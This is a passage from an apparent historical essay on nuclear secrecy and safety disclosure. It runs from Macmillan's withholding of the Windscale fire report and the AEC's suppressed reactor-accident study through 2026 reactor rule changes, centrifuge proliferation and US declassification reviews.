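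His own words were more misleading than the omissions. He told the Commons that the fire had started during "a routine maintenance operation", which made the accident look like a mistake in a familiar job. He was right to deny a rumour of a secret experiment, for which Penney had found no evidence, but British engineers still understood Wigner releases poorly. David Mosey, a nuclear safety specialist, found that the operators' only formal written guidance was a memo of fewer than a hundred words.

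Macmillan's introduction to the White Paper attributed the accident partly to poor instruments and partly to faults of judgement by staff, whom he did not name. Journalists looked for the culprits, and at least one man who had been absent throughout was wrongly identified in public. Lorna Arnold, the Authority's official historian, later concluded that the accident was inevitable and that the staff were brave and resourceful. According to *No stranger to fall-out* (Barnaby, 1998), she said a well-known man had pressed her to leave out her criticism of the government's treatment of the staff. Penney's full report would have given readers more evidence about the equipment and instructions the staff had to work with, though it would not have cleared them by itself, because Penney also blamed the second heating.

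When Harold Davies, another member, asked for a completely independent committee in future, Macmillan admitted that "all the people who really are the experts" worked for the Authority "in one way or another". He had chosen Sir Alexander Fleck to lead the follow-up inquiries for his general scientific knowledge, not as an atomic specialist. The state monopoly caused much of this shortage of independent experts, since Britain had few other employers for reactor engineers. Secrecy made it worse, because scientists elsewhere could not study the piles well enough to become independent critics.

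### Why Macmillan refused

Macmillan was trying to end the American ban on sharing nuclear information with Britain. In late October he returned from Washington with President Eisenhower's promise to ask Congress to change the law. Daxue Sun, an engineer at Sellafield, quotes a note in which Macmillan worried that publishing Penney's report might "put in jeopardy our chance of getting Congress to agree".

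Macmillan took the report seriously. His private secretary had attached a short summary and a note suggesting that he would not want to read something so technical, but Arnold found that he had annotated every page of his copy in red. She told Barnaby that Macmillan feared the accident would help the Americans who still opposed cooperation.

He also had domestic reasons. He thought the report had "been prepared with scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness", and expected it to shake public confidence in the nuclear programme. In the Commons he spoke of protecting the worldwide reputation of British scientists, and one member reminded him how valuable exports of nuclear power stations could be.

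Military security does not explain well why Macmillan withheld the report. The Authority knew better than he did what a rival could learn from it, and had wanted to publish. Macmillan also withheld it from Sir Christopher Hinton. Hinton had directed the building of Windscale and was now in charge of the electricity industry's new nuclear stations, and keeping the report's lessons about reactor accidents from him did nothing to hide them from the Soviet Union.

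Nobody can say whether publishing the accident report would have lost Britain the Mutual Defense Agreement of 1958, which Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* identifies as the first durable nuclear arrangement between Britain and the United States. Arnold thought that Britain's success with its own hydrogen bomb did most to persuade the Americans, and Britain tested one on the day the White Paper came out. If she was right, Congress might have approved the agreement despite an embarrassing report. Macmillan could not have known that in October. His fear of losing the agreement came directly from the American secrecy law, which had made British access to nuclear information depend on a vote in Congress.

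### How much was really secret?

Other evidence supports the government's claim to have been fairly open. In a House of Lords debate on 21 November 1957, one peer called the White Paper very frank and detailed (Hansard, 1957). Macmillan had refused to promise to publish Fleck's reports, but he released the final technical one as another White Paper in July 1958 (Hansard, 1958). Dunster, in *District Surveys following the Windscale Incident, October 1957*, described the Authority's measurements in detail at a United Nations conference in 1958.

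In February 1988 a minister, Michael Spicer, told Parliament that Authority employees had mentioned the release of polonium-210, a highly dangerous radioactive metal, in two papers published in 1958, one of them in the journal *Nature*. Hansard (1988) gives both references. The information was therefore public, though few people living near Windscale would have read either paper. Some later accounts of the fire describe the release as coming to light only long afterwards.

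That January, Spicer had also told Parliament that the newly released records added nothing to what was already public about the causes or effects of the fire (Hansard, 1988). He had an interest in defending the government's record, but the White Paper's summary of the causes broadly supports his claim. His answer did not cover Macmillan's reasons for suppressing the report, or the fuller evidence about management and the fight to control the fire.

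Officials were much less open about earlier leaks. In the years before the fire, fuel cartridges sometimes burst inside the piles or missed the water channel meant to catch them. Frank Leslie, a scientist, found radioactivity around the site and in the nearby village, but officials kept his finding secret even from the plant's staff. In early 1957 strontium-90, which collects in bone, escaped from the site, and the government concealed that too. Later studies attributed much of the contamination near Windscale to leaks before the fire. Secrecy about those leaks could have increased people's exposure, because families did not know they might need to avoid local food. Suppressing Penney's report could not have had that effect, because the milk ban was already in force.

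### How many cancers?

Scientists have usually estimated the fire's health effects by adding up small doses to very large numbers of people and multiplying the total by a standard risk. One such calculation gives about 190 cancers, about 100 of them fatal. Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007) reports that researchers concluded the fire had released twice as much radioactive material as previously estimated and might have caused several dozen more cancers.

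Studies of people who lived nearby have not found the expected increase. McNally and colleagues followed 4,709 people born between 1950 and 1958 in the more contaminated parts of the county. Five of them developed thyroid cancer between 1981 and 2020, compared with about seven expected from the rate in the rest of the county. None of the five was born in the most contaminated area, but only 643 of the people studied were.

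With so few cases, the study could have missed a modest increase, though probably not one much above 50 percent. It also covered only thyroid cancer near the plant. A hundred or so extra cancers of all kinds across Britain and Europe would be impossible to detect among the millions that occur anyway. McNally and colleagues suspect that the standard method overstates the risk of small doses, and they credit the milk ban with reducing the highest doses. Another study, published in 2010, found no significant long-term harm to workers who had dealt with the accident. The true number of cancers could be close to zero or in the hundreds.

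### The Soviet accident near Kyshtym

Eleven days before staff found the Windscale fire, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals. The tank's cooling system had failed, and the waste had dried out and overheated. The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of it fell close to the plant, but about 2 million curies drifted over an area where some 270,000 people lived. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the closed city beside the plant did not appear on maps. It rates 6 on the seven-level international scale for nuclear accidents, while Windscale rates 5, as Hampshire (2025) notes in *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1*.

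Soviet officials did not warn the people in the cloud's path. A week later they began to evacuate the nearest villages without saying why. They eventually moved about 10,000 people, but residents of some villages waited almost two years. In the three worst-affected villages, residents received an average dose about 260 times the typical annual dose from natural sources. Secrecy probably did far more direct harm here than at Windscale, because a warning in the first days could have kept people indoors and away from contaminated food. The number of deaths is still unknown.

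The Soviet government did not begin to release its records of the 1957 Kyshtym accident until 1989. Vague reports had reached Western newspapers in 1958, but the accident became widely known only in 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet scientist, described it in *New Scientist*. People in the Western nuclear industry ridiculed him, although another Soviet scientist soon confirmed the core of his account.

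The CIA had known about the accident at the secret Soviet plant since 1959 but had not told the public. Critics who obtained its files under the Freedom of Information Act concluded that it had wanted to protect the young American nuclear industry. That motive is plausible but hard to prove, because the agency also had an ordinary reason to hide how much it could learn about the plant.

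## What happened when one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power?

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to keep it safe. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992) describes the agency as the industry's supplier, subsidizer and publicist as well as its inspector and enforcer. Many of the people best able to judge a reactor's safety worked at laboratories the AEC paid for. Walker had full access to the records and is blunt about what he found in them, even though he wrote as the official historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work.

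### The insurance law and the first accident study

Companies did not want to build reactors without insurance. Their representatives told Congress that they could never rule out a disaster, and that one might cost more than any private insurer could pay. Insurers offered up to $60 million per plant, more than they had ever offered for any hazard. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added up to $500 million from the government. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, had suggested the $500 million figure, which was rather arbitrary. If an accident cost more than the total of $560 million, the victims would have to ask Congress for the rest.

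Before it acted, the Joint Committee asked the AEC how likely a major accident was and how much harm it could do. The AEC gave the job to scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, who finished their report, WASH-740, in March 1957. They assumed a reactor that could supply 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. In the worst of their three cases, a large amount of its radioactivity escaped in very unfavourable conditions, causing up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. The new law would have covered 8 percent of the property damage.

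The scientists had too little operating experience to calculate how likely this was, so they reported experts' opinions, which ranged from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year.

The Price-Anderson Act made any later estimate of accident damage awkward for the AEC. If a severe accident could do little harm, taxpayers had no reason to insure the industry. If it could devastate a region, people would ask why the AEC was licensing reactors near them. The agency answered that such an accident would be terrible but almost impossible, though it had no good data to show that one was so unlikely. Coal companies, which competed with nuclear power, were already asking in public why a safe industry needed government insurance.

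### The update of 1964 and 1965

Price-Anderson applied only to plants licensed before August 1967. At a hearing in 1964, Chet Holifield, a leading member of the Joint Committee, asked almost in passing whether the AEC would update the Brookhaven study before requesting an extension of the act. Ramey, by then an AEC commissioner, answered "Yes, sir."

A Brookhaven team under Kenneth Downes, an engineer, began work that summer and hoped to finish in three months. Clifford Beck, a physicist and the AEC's deputy director of regulation, led a steering committee of agency officials. At their first meeting they agreed to be as objective as possible, and that the report should be neither so pessimistic that it turned the public against nuclear energy nor so optimistic that it looked like a whitewash. Some expected better results than in 1957, because engineers had learned a good deal since. But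 utilities were now ordering much larger reactors, which contain more radioactive material.

Downes understood his task as finding the most pessimistic accident "that cannot be shown false". By December his team had modeled a reactor supplying 1,000 megawatts of electricity. In the model, the core melted and dropped to the bottom of its steel vessel, every safety system failed, and a large hole opened in the containment building, the outer shell meant to trap radioactivity. Downes told the committee that the accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania.

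AEC officials complained that he was ignoring the safety systems. The Brookhaven scientists replied that nobody had proved those systems would work. Assuming they worked would have produced a much less frightening result, but it would have undermined the case for Price-Anderson, because a containment building that held would leave little damage to insure.

Beck hoped that a low probability of catastrophe would balance the frightening consequences, and hired a contractor, the Planning Research Corporation, to calculate the probability. From records covering a combined 1,500 years of reactor operation, the company was 95 percent confident that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor per year.

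That limit reflects limited operating experience more than the danger of reactors. If the true chance were one in 500 per reactor-year, the probability of 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be (1 − 1/500)^1,500, or about 5 percent. A clean record of that length makes a higher chance unlikely, but it cannot show that the chance is one in a million. The company thought the real figure was lower, but Wellock (2021) points out in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that a rate of one in 500 would mean two major accidents a year among 1,000 reactors. A second method, which relied partly on judgement, gave chances between one in 100 million and one in ten quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff considered both sets of estimates useless.

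| | WASH-740 (1957) | Update (1964–65) |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical output of reactor | 100–200 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
| Worst-case deaths | 3,400 | 45,000 in one early estimate, soon dropped |
| Worst-case property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion |
| Chance per reactor-year | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion (expert opinion) | At most 1 in 500 (statistical limit) |

In January 1965 Brookhaven completed a draft that gave no damage figures, only a statement that damage would be no less than in the 1957 study and could be "substantially greater". The team planned to put the $17 billion estimate in a separate, later document. The estimate was about two and a half times the 1957 figure, although in December the team had expected consequences forty to a hundred times worse.

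### A two-page letter

Beck showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, partly because colleagues hoped industry experts could offer information that would soften the results. The committee's chairman, Harold Vann, suggested that the AEC tell Congress briefly that the update was unfinished. In February many delegates at a meeting of the American Nuclear Society urged the AEC to abandon the update.

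The five commissioners did not hear about the problem until March. One of them, the lawyer John Palfrey, wanted to publish the Brookhaven work. The AEC was then considering reactors in large cities. Palfrey wrote that the agency was in effect calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations, but not small enough" for manufacturers to accept, and that holding back the work would make it "look still worse".

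He lost the argument and eventually went along with the decision. On 18 June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter, after showing Holifield a draft. Seaborg wrote, without giving figures, that a major accident had become even less likely but could do substantially more damage than the 1957 study had estimated, and that both points strengthened the case for extending Price-Anderson. Ramey persuaded the editors of *Nucleonics*, a trade journal, not to print anything about the study. Congress extended the law for ten years.

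In August David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, asked Palfrey for the new report. Palfrey had mentioned it in a speech the previous December, but he replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". This was true only in the sense that the commissioners had decided not to finish one. Pesonen did not believe Palfrey, and in *The Nation* that October he accused the AEC of suppressing the study.

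The agency withheld the drafts for eight years and refused a request for them from Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska. It released them in 1973, after Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue.

### Where the 45,000 deaths come from

The release made an estimate of 45,000 deaths famous. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* attributes it to "an updated 1965 issue of the report". Nuclear Monitor (2007), an antinuclear newsletter, also describes it as a finding of a completed study.

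Walker, who worked from the AEC's files, traces the number to an early estimate in the project that an accident could kill as many as 45,000 people. It was not a conclusion, and there was no 1965 edition. Brookhaven soon decided to leave out deaths and injuries because the figures were so uncertain and sure to provoke an emotional reaction. The AEC did withhold a real calculation, but that calculation assumed that every safety system would fail at once, and the AEC's own scientists had already dropped it.

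Walker thinks engineers lost little when the AEC withheld the update. The update contained no important new method, and its main result, that a bigger reactor would do more damage if everything failed, was obvious. But he calls the decision "inept as well as ill-advised". The AEC had consulted the industry while misleading the public about whether the study existed, and it gave its opponents a grievance that lasted longer than any bad publicity in 1965 would have.

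His point about engineers needs qualifying, because the drafts had raised the question of how likely a severe accident was, and the AEC then avoided it for years. In 1972 the agency hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to answer it. The AEC's general manager hoped the answer would "bury" WASH-740. Ramey resisted any estimate of casualties and told colleagues that he was against the study if it showed even one death.

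Rasmussen's team traced the sequences of equipment failures that could lead to an accident and combined their probabilities. Their August 1974 draft put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 17,000, far above the one in a million that regulators had assumed. The team also found that the main danger came from small leaks and human error, while regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. In 1979 a small leak and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

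The AEC invited comments on that draft. Its own staff called the work a breakthrough but thought the estimated frequency of core melting much too high (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974). Other critics found serious flaws, and in 1979 the NRC partly disowned the study. Even so, the AEC had learned more from it than from years of reassurance. Publishing the Brookhaven drafts earlier might have forced the AEC to start sooner, although in 1965 engineers had only begun to apply the study's methods, which came from the missile programme, to reactors.

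### The dispute over emergency cooling

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, at first about 7 percent of what it produces at full power. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to replace it quickly or the fuel may melt. Until the mid-1960s the AEC relied on the containment building as the last barrier. In 1966 its reviewers realised that the molten core of one of the new, larger reactors might break through the containment building too. The agency then put much more weight on preventing a core from melting, which meant relying on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested in a full-sized reactor.

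Late in 1970, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that the emergency water might not reach the core. In May 1971 a group from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), independent experts who advised the AEC, met officials in Chicago to discuss the problem. *Reactor Safety Research Subcommittee Meeting* (ACRS, 1971), the minutes, records that Morris Rosen of the regulatory staff criticised the computer programs used to predict such accidents. He said that people who knew the programs well did not believe their results, but he considered it an acceptable risk to keep reactors running until a larger test was complete.

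The same minutes show how the AEC's two jobs conflicted. Its regulators depended on the division that developed reactors to pay for research that might show the reactors were unsafe. An official from that division told the meeting that spending on safety research ought to fall over time, and that the division did not feel obliged to maintain a "sufficient" research programme. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser on the regulatory side, complained that the division had been slow to help when he needed $100,000 moved to an urgent safety question, though it eventually found the money.

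In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the rules were inadequate, and the AEC held public hearings from January 1972 into 1973. Rosen was among the AEC experts who questioned the rules at the hearings. According to Wellock, opponents accused the AEC of stifling a dissenting staff witness, and the agency came across as a zealous promoter with little commitment to safety.

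In December 1973 the AEC adopted somewhat stricter rules, which lowered the highest temperature allowed for the fuel's metal casing in such an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. When a larger test reactor in Idaho finally simulated a major pipe break in 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted. The critics had been right that the AEC did not know whether the systems would work, but the systems worked better than the critics had feared.

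### Gofman and Tamplin

John Gofman, a physician and nuclear chemist, ran an AEC-funded programme at the Livermore weapons laboratory on the health effects of radiation. In 1969 his colleague Arthur Tamplin examined a claim by the physicist Ernest Sternglass that fallout had killed some 400,000 American infants, and calculated that the number was at most about 4,000. AEC officials welcomed the rebuttal but pressed Tamplin to publish his own estimate separately, in a specialist journal, which he refused to do.

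Gofman and Tamplin then estimated that about 32,000 more Americans would die of cancer each year if the whole population received the maximum average dose the AEC allowed, 0.17 rad a year. They called for a limit ten times lower. The AEC correctly objected that actual exposure from nuclear power was far below the limit, but this did not explain why the limit had to be so high. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated between 3,000 and 15,000 deaths a year at the same dose, but agreed that the limit was higher than it needed to be.

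By then Livermore had taken away most of Tamplin's staff, and Gofman soon lost his AEC funding. The AEC denied that it was punishing them. Whatever the motive, any scientist who depended on the agency's money could see the risk of criticising it. None of this involved classified information, and both men published their estimates and testified before Congress.

### The end of the AEC

Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. In January 1975 the new NRC took over licensing and safety, while the Department of Energy's short-lived predecessor took over weapons, research and promotion. Distrust of the AEC was one reason for the breakup, but President Nixon also wanted a single agency for energy research, and other committees in Congress had begun to challenge the Joint Committee's control of nuclear matters.

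### How much did secrecy contribute?

Classification law did very little of this harm. The AEC published WASH-740 and showed drafts of the update to an industry committee, and Palfrey discussed the project in a public speech. Wellock writes that the update "was not released to the public, but it was not secret". If Congress had repealed the nuclear secrecy law in 1960, the AEC could still have withheld the drafts. Pesonen could not use the Freedom of Information Act because Congress did not pass it until 1966.

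The conflict of interest explains much more. Some of the strongest objections to publishing the figures came from the AEC's reactor development division and the companies it was trying to help. The commissioners mainly feared that the figures would slow the growth of nuclear power.

Habits formed in secret work probably made the decision easier. The AEC had spent its early years deciding what the public could know, and the Joint Committee was used to settling matters with it in private. Holifield, whose question had started the update, approved a letter that left out the update's main result. The reactor safety advisers began holding public meetings only in 1973, according to the foreword to NRC's *A Compilation of Reports of The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1985). The influence of habit is hard to measure because officials do not usually record it as a reason for their decisions.

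The NRC's record suggests that an agency may hide bad news even when it has no duty to promote nuclear power and no weapons programme to protect. In 1981 the Sandia laboratory completed new worst-case estimates for the commission, which for some reactors were higher than the 45,000 deaths estimated in the 1960s. According to Nuclear Monitor, the NRC did not release them until the Union of Concerned Scientists and a congressman, Edward Markey, forced it to in 1982. Fear of alarming the public may have been enough to make the NRC withhold them.

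### Reactor regulation since 2025

The 1974 separation has recently become less clear. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), which states that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". The commission must decide on a new reactor within 18 months, cut its safety advisory committee to the legal minimum and reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. The order argues that excessive caution is also harmful, and notes that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. It also cites a 2024 law in which Congress told the commission not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily.

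The NRC has made many of the resulting changes in public. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal published that July. In October the commission finished a rule that lets companies support licence applications with results from reactors the Energy Department or the military has tested. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the commission had received 136 comments and that applicants must still prove they meet its safety requirements. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the commission announced in November that the advisory committee would concentrate on novel designs and other significant safety issues.

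*Trump slashing reactor safety and security rules*, by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, argues that the country has "come full circle" to the days when promotion came first. That is an exaggeration for the NRC, which does not fund reactors or build weapons. The comparison fits the Department of Energy better. Another order of May 2025 told the department to get at least three experimental commercial reactors running by 4 July 2026. The department's Office of Nuclear Energy runs the programme, and NPR (2025) reported that the NRC was only consulting on it. The department therefore has to both meet the deadline and decide whether the reactors are safe enough to start.

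In late 2025 and early 2026 the department rewrote its safety and security rules for these reactors and gave them to the ten companies in the programme, but not to the public. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) found that the new rules were 750 pages shorter, a cut of about two-thirds, and had looser requirements in areas such as guards' training and groundwater. The department replied that it had shared early copies to help develop a faster review process and was maintaining safety standards. However, NPR's copies were marked "Approved" and had no sign that they were drafts. Outside experts could not judge whether the shorter rules were weaker until they had seen them.

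The department published the rules in February, a month after NPR first reported on them. As in 1965, officials had consulted the industry but not the public, and they had done so without classifying anything. The delay was months instead of eight years, but these rules governed real reactors on a tight schedule. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that four of them had started a chain reaction by 4 July.

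## What followed when nuclear secrets were released?

Once the Department of Energy published its reactor rules in 2026, outsiders could judge whether it had been right to withhold them. Declassifying nuclear secrets allows a similar check, because a secret whose release does no harm may not have needed protecting. Earlier releases had mixed results. The Smyth Report helped Soviet engineers, the fusion papers of 1958 mostly helped fusion research, and people learned from the Hanford documents released in 1986 about radiation they had already been exposed to.

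This test is rough because officials tend to release what they think least dangerous, so a harmless release is weak evidence about the secrets they kept. A country that builds a bomb after a release might also have built one without it.

### Atoms for Peace and India's bomb

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, a policy known as Atoms for Peace, partly because the Soviet Union would soon be able to offer such help itself. Congress loosened the law in 1954, and the AEC began declassifying its files. It reviewed 30,773 secret reports between April 1955 and February 1956 and declassified 10,916, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*. Critics came to regret most the releases on reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel. By January 1960 the AEC had declassified nearly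 everything about isolating and handling plutonium. The nuclear power industry wanted this information, but a weapons programme could use it too.

In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Raja Ramanna, 1987* (1987), Raja Ramanna, who led the team behind India's 1974 nuclear test, recalled "a torrent of literature" at the first United Nations conference on atomic energy, held in Geneva in 1955 after years of secrecy. In 1958, India decided to build the reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay, that supplied the plutonium for the test. Ramanna said India had wanted the plant to make nuclear power cheaper and to fuel future reactors. Isidor Rabi, who chaired the AEC's scientific advisers, had warned the State Department in September 1955 that without effective controls "even a country like India" would turn to weapons once it had plutonium.

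The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* agrees with critics that India and Pakistan would have found it much harder to build the bomb without the programme. But Atoms for Peace supplied far more than papers. The United States trained foreign scientists and sold India ten tons of heavy water for a research reactor that Canada provided. India's plutonium came from that reactor, and without it the papers on extracting plutonium would have been no use. American policy ordinarily required customers to send used fuel to the United States for processing, but officials did not enforce their rules strictly. Much of the harm therefore came from exports and weak controls rather than from declassification.

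India would probably have succeeded without the papers, but later. Its scientists had been planning for atomic energy since 1944, and they built their first reactor themselves, apart from the fuel, which came from Britain. *India's Atomic Energy Programme*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, also describes a country that chose self-reliance over easier options. Such accounts may understate foreign help. Soviet chemists had to redevelop their extraction process from scratch even with stolen information. This suggests that published chemistry saved India a good deal of time, though nobody has shown how much.

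The Arms Control Association also credits Atoms for Peace with creating the international agency and its inspections, which later helped stop military programmes in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. Those benefits came from offering countries help in return for promises and inspections. The United States could probably have made the same offer without publishing so much about reprocessing.

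### The centrifuge and A. Q. Khan

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. General Groves dropped the method during the war because the trial machines kept breaking down. Gernot Zippe helped solve many of the method's problems while a prisoner in the Soviet Union. After his release, he worked on an unclassified project at the University of Virginia, through which the United States learned of Soviet advances.

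The AEC soon reconsidered that openness. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes a study that the contractor Union Carbide finished in February 1960. It concluded that a small, hidden centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. A highly industrial country such as Sweden might need five years to produce uranium for weapons, an intermediate one such as Brazil six and a half, and a non-industrial one such as Egypt eight, with outside help.

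In 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to classify further work on centrifuges. Some of those involved doubted that this would help. British experts pointed out that enough was already public for someone to build inefficient machines. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, thought control might be almost impossible but "worth trying". The West Germans feared that new secrecy would make their civilian research look military, and insisted that the talks be confidential. The talks leaked, and a front-page story in *The New York Times* that October made it publicly known that centrifuges mattered.

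The agreement also showed how far other countries had caught up. Kleemans notes in a history of Dutch and Norwegian nuclear research that the two countries had asked the United States for secret information in 1946. By 1960 the Americans were asking Europeans to keep their own work secret.

The AEC tightly restricted centrifuge information within the United States. By late 1966 only 495 Americans had held clearances for it, compared with more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons. But in the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, stole centrifuge designs from the joint British, Dutch and German enrichment project. He had access to them through his job, so the secrecy agreement failed to stop him in the same way that wartime secrecy had failed to stop Klaus Fuchs.

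The theft gave Pakistan tested designs, but it still had to buy equipment abroad through secret networks and learn to make the machines work. It could produce uranium for a bomb by about the mid-1980s, which roughly matched Union Carbide's prediction that a non-industrial country with help would take eight years. Khan's organisation later supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. Burr reports that experts still dispute whether the transfers gave Iran a meaningful head start.

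Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly any state could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help. Kemp, a nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, based this on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that fourteen of them had succeeded with few people and minimal technical resources. He told MIT News (*3 Questions*) that technology had been a real barrier, but that this barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Libya, and possibly Iraq, struggled mainly because they could not manage a research programme. Others, such as Italy and Sweden, developed centrifuges but never built weapons.

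Kemp's evidence counts against permanent secrecy more than against the 1960 decision. If the barrier lasted until the 1970s or 1980s, hiding the best designs could have delayed some countries by ten years or more. It would have delayed Pakistan less because of the theft. Kemp's conclusion implies that Pakistan could eventually have designed a basic machine itself, so Khan probably saved it years of work rather than giving it a capability it could never have developed.

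### O'Leary opens the files

On 7 December 1993, Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's Secretary of Energy, began releasing information on a scale the department had never attempted. She disclosed 204 secret underground nuclear tests. Over the next three years she released figures for the country's plutonium and highly enriched uranium, early stockpile totals and most of the classified research on laser fusion. A *Washington Times* columnist compared her first announcement to the attack on Pearl Harbor, which also took place on 7 December.

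O'Leary's critics feared that the releases would help other countries build bombs, but most of the information was of little use for that. A weapons designer cannot learn how to make a bomb work from the number of tests. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* names groups, from Greenpeace to the League of Women Voters, that wanted the stockpile data so they could judge policy. Test scientists, historians and people living near the plants also had requests. A Federation of American Scientists review of Wellerstein's book calls O'Leary's initiative the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since the Smyth Report. The reviewer, who was marginally involved in it, concedes that its lasting effect was limited because her successors did not share her commitment.

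Whether the United States published its stockpile total has depended on who was in office. After the 2010 release, the Obama administration published a figure nearly every year. The Trump administration stopped in 2019, and the Biden administration resumed in 2021, paused, and in July 2024 reported 3,748 warheads as of the previous September. No known harm followed these disclosures, and by then the United States and Russia had long exchanged data on their deployed long-range weapons under treaties. Other information stayed secret. Unredacted's *7,00 Warheads in NATO’s Forces* (2015) criticizes the government for still treating the presence of American bombs in countries such as Italy and Turkey as an official secret, although it was widely known.

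### Higher fences around less

O'Leary asked the National Academy of Sciences to review her department's secrecy. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995), recommended "high fences around narrow areas", meaning very strict protection for a few clearly defined subjects and little or none for the rest. An earlier study for the department had found that nearly all of its staff believed there was too much to protect, and that this interfered with guarding what mattered.

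The council wanted to reverse the logic of "born secret" by requiring officials to show that the damage from release outweighed both the public benefit and the cost of keeping the secret. Officials would also have to explain publicly why each subject remained secret. The council did not think a leak should automatically lead to declassification, because declassifying leaked information could confirm that it was true.

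Its most useful observation was that the end of the Cold War had changed which secrets were dangerous. The Soviet Union had cared about the size of the American arsenal but did not need old bomb designs. A poorer country or a terrorist group would care little about the arsenal's size but would want the old designs, since a simple one might suit its abilities better than a modern one. Stockpile figures therefore become safer to release as they age, but designs may not.

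The department then had about 280 million classified pages, by its own uncertain estimate. The National Research Council calculated that reviewing them by the usual methods would take almost 9,000 person-years. Direct costs were nearly $100 million a year. The council thought the indirect costs, in lost productivity and accountability, were probably several times larger, but it had no firm measurement of them.

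A follow-up review by about 50 specialists, published in 1997, proposed that the department protect 137 topics more strictly and that Congress abolish the born-secret rule, but Congress kept it. The review also concluded that classification could delay a country's first nuclear weapon but not prevent it, and could do more to slow the development of advanced weapons.

### Why Congress ordered a new search

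Large releases do let real secrets out. In the 1970s the AEC and its successors declassified about 1.5 million documents in a single programme. At Los Alamos in early 1973, some 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days, about 470 per person per day. One reviewer's approval was enough to declassify a document, and reviewers sometimes approved documents outside their own fields. Congress's auditors later found that 6 percent of the documents declassified there should have stayed secret. These included the weapons report that turned up on the library's open shelves during the *Progressive* case.

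A similar problem arose after 1995, when President Clinton introduced automatic declassification for most old non-nuclear secrets. Agencies opened whole series of files after checking only samples, and some of the files contained nuclear information. In October 1998 Congress required a page-by-page search for nuclear information in such files, unless they were highly unlikely to contain any. The next year it extended the search to files already open to the public.

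Two spying scandals strengthened support for the search of public archives but did not start it. In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on advanced American warheads. Intelligence analysts had concluded the month before that China's sources included espionage, declassified American information and its own research, but they could not determine how much each had contributed. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, lost his job in March 1999 amid suspicion that he had spied for China. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secret files but never with espionage, and he spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one count. The judge apologised to him for his treatment. Both affairs mainly concerned information that was still secret, which the search could not have protected.

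By August 2006 the Department of Energy had searched about 204 million pages and withdrawn 6,640 of them, or about one in 31,000. The work had cost nearly $22 million (Aftergood 2006, *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*), which is about 11 cents per page searched but $3,300 per page withdrawn. An early audit had put the number of withdrawn pages higher, at 14,890, perhaps because it counted whole documents and not just the pages that contained secrets.

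Most of the withdrawn pages were about the numbers and locations of old weapons rather than their design. Harmless pages were withdrawn too. The Department of Energy once removed seven reels of microfilm, with 2,100 harmless pages, to secure nine sensitive ones, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Department of Energy Finds 9 Needles in Declassified Haystack*.

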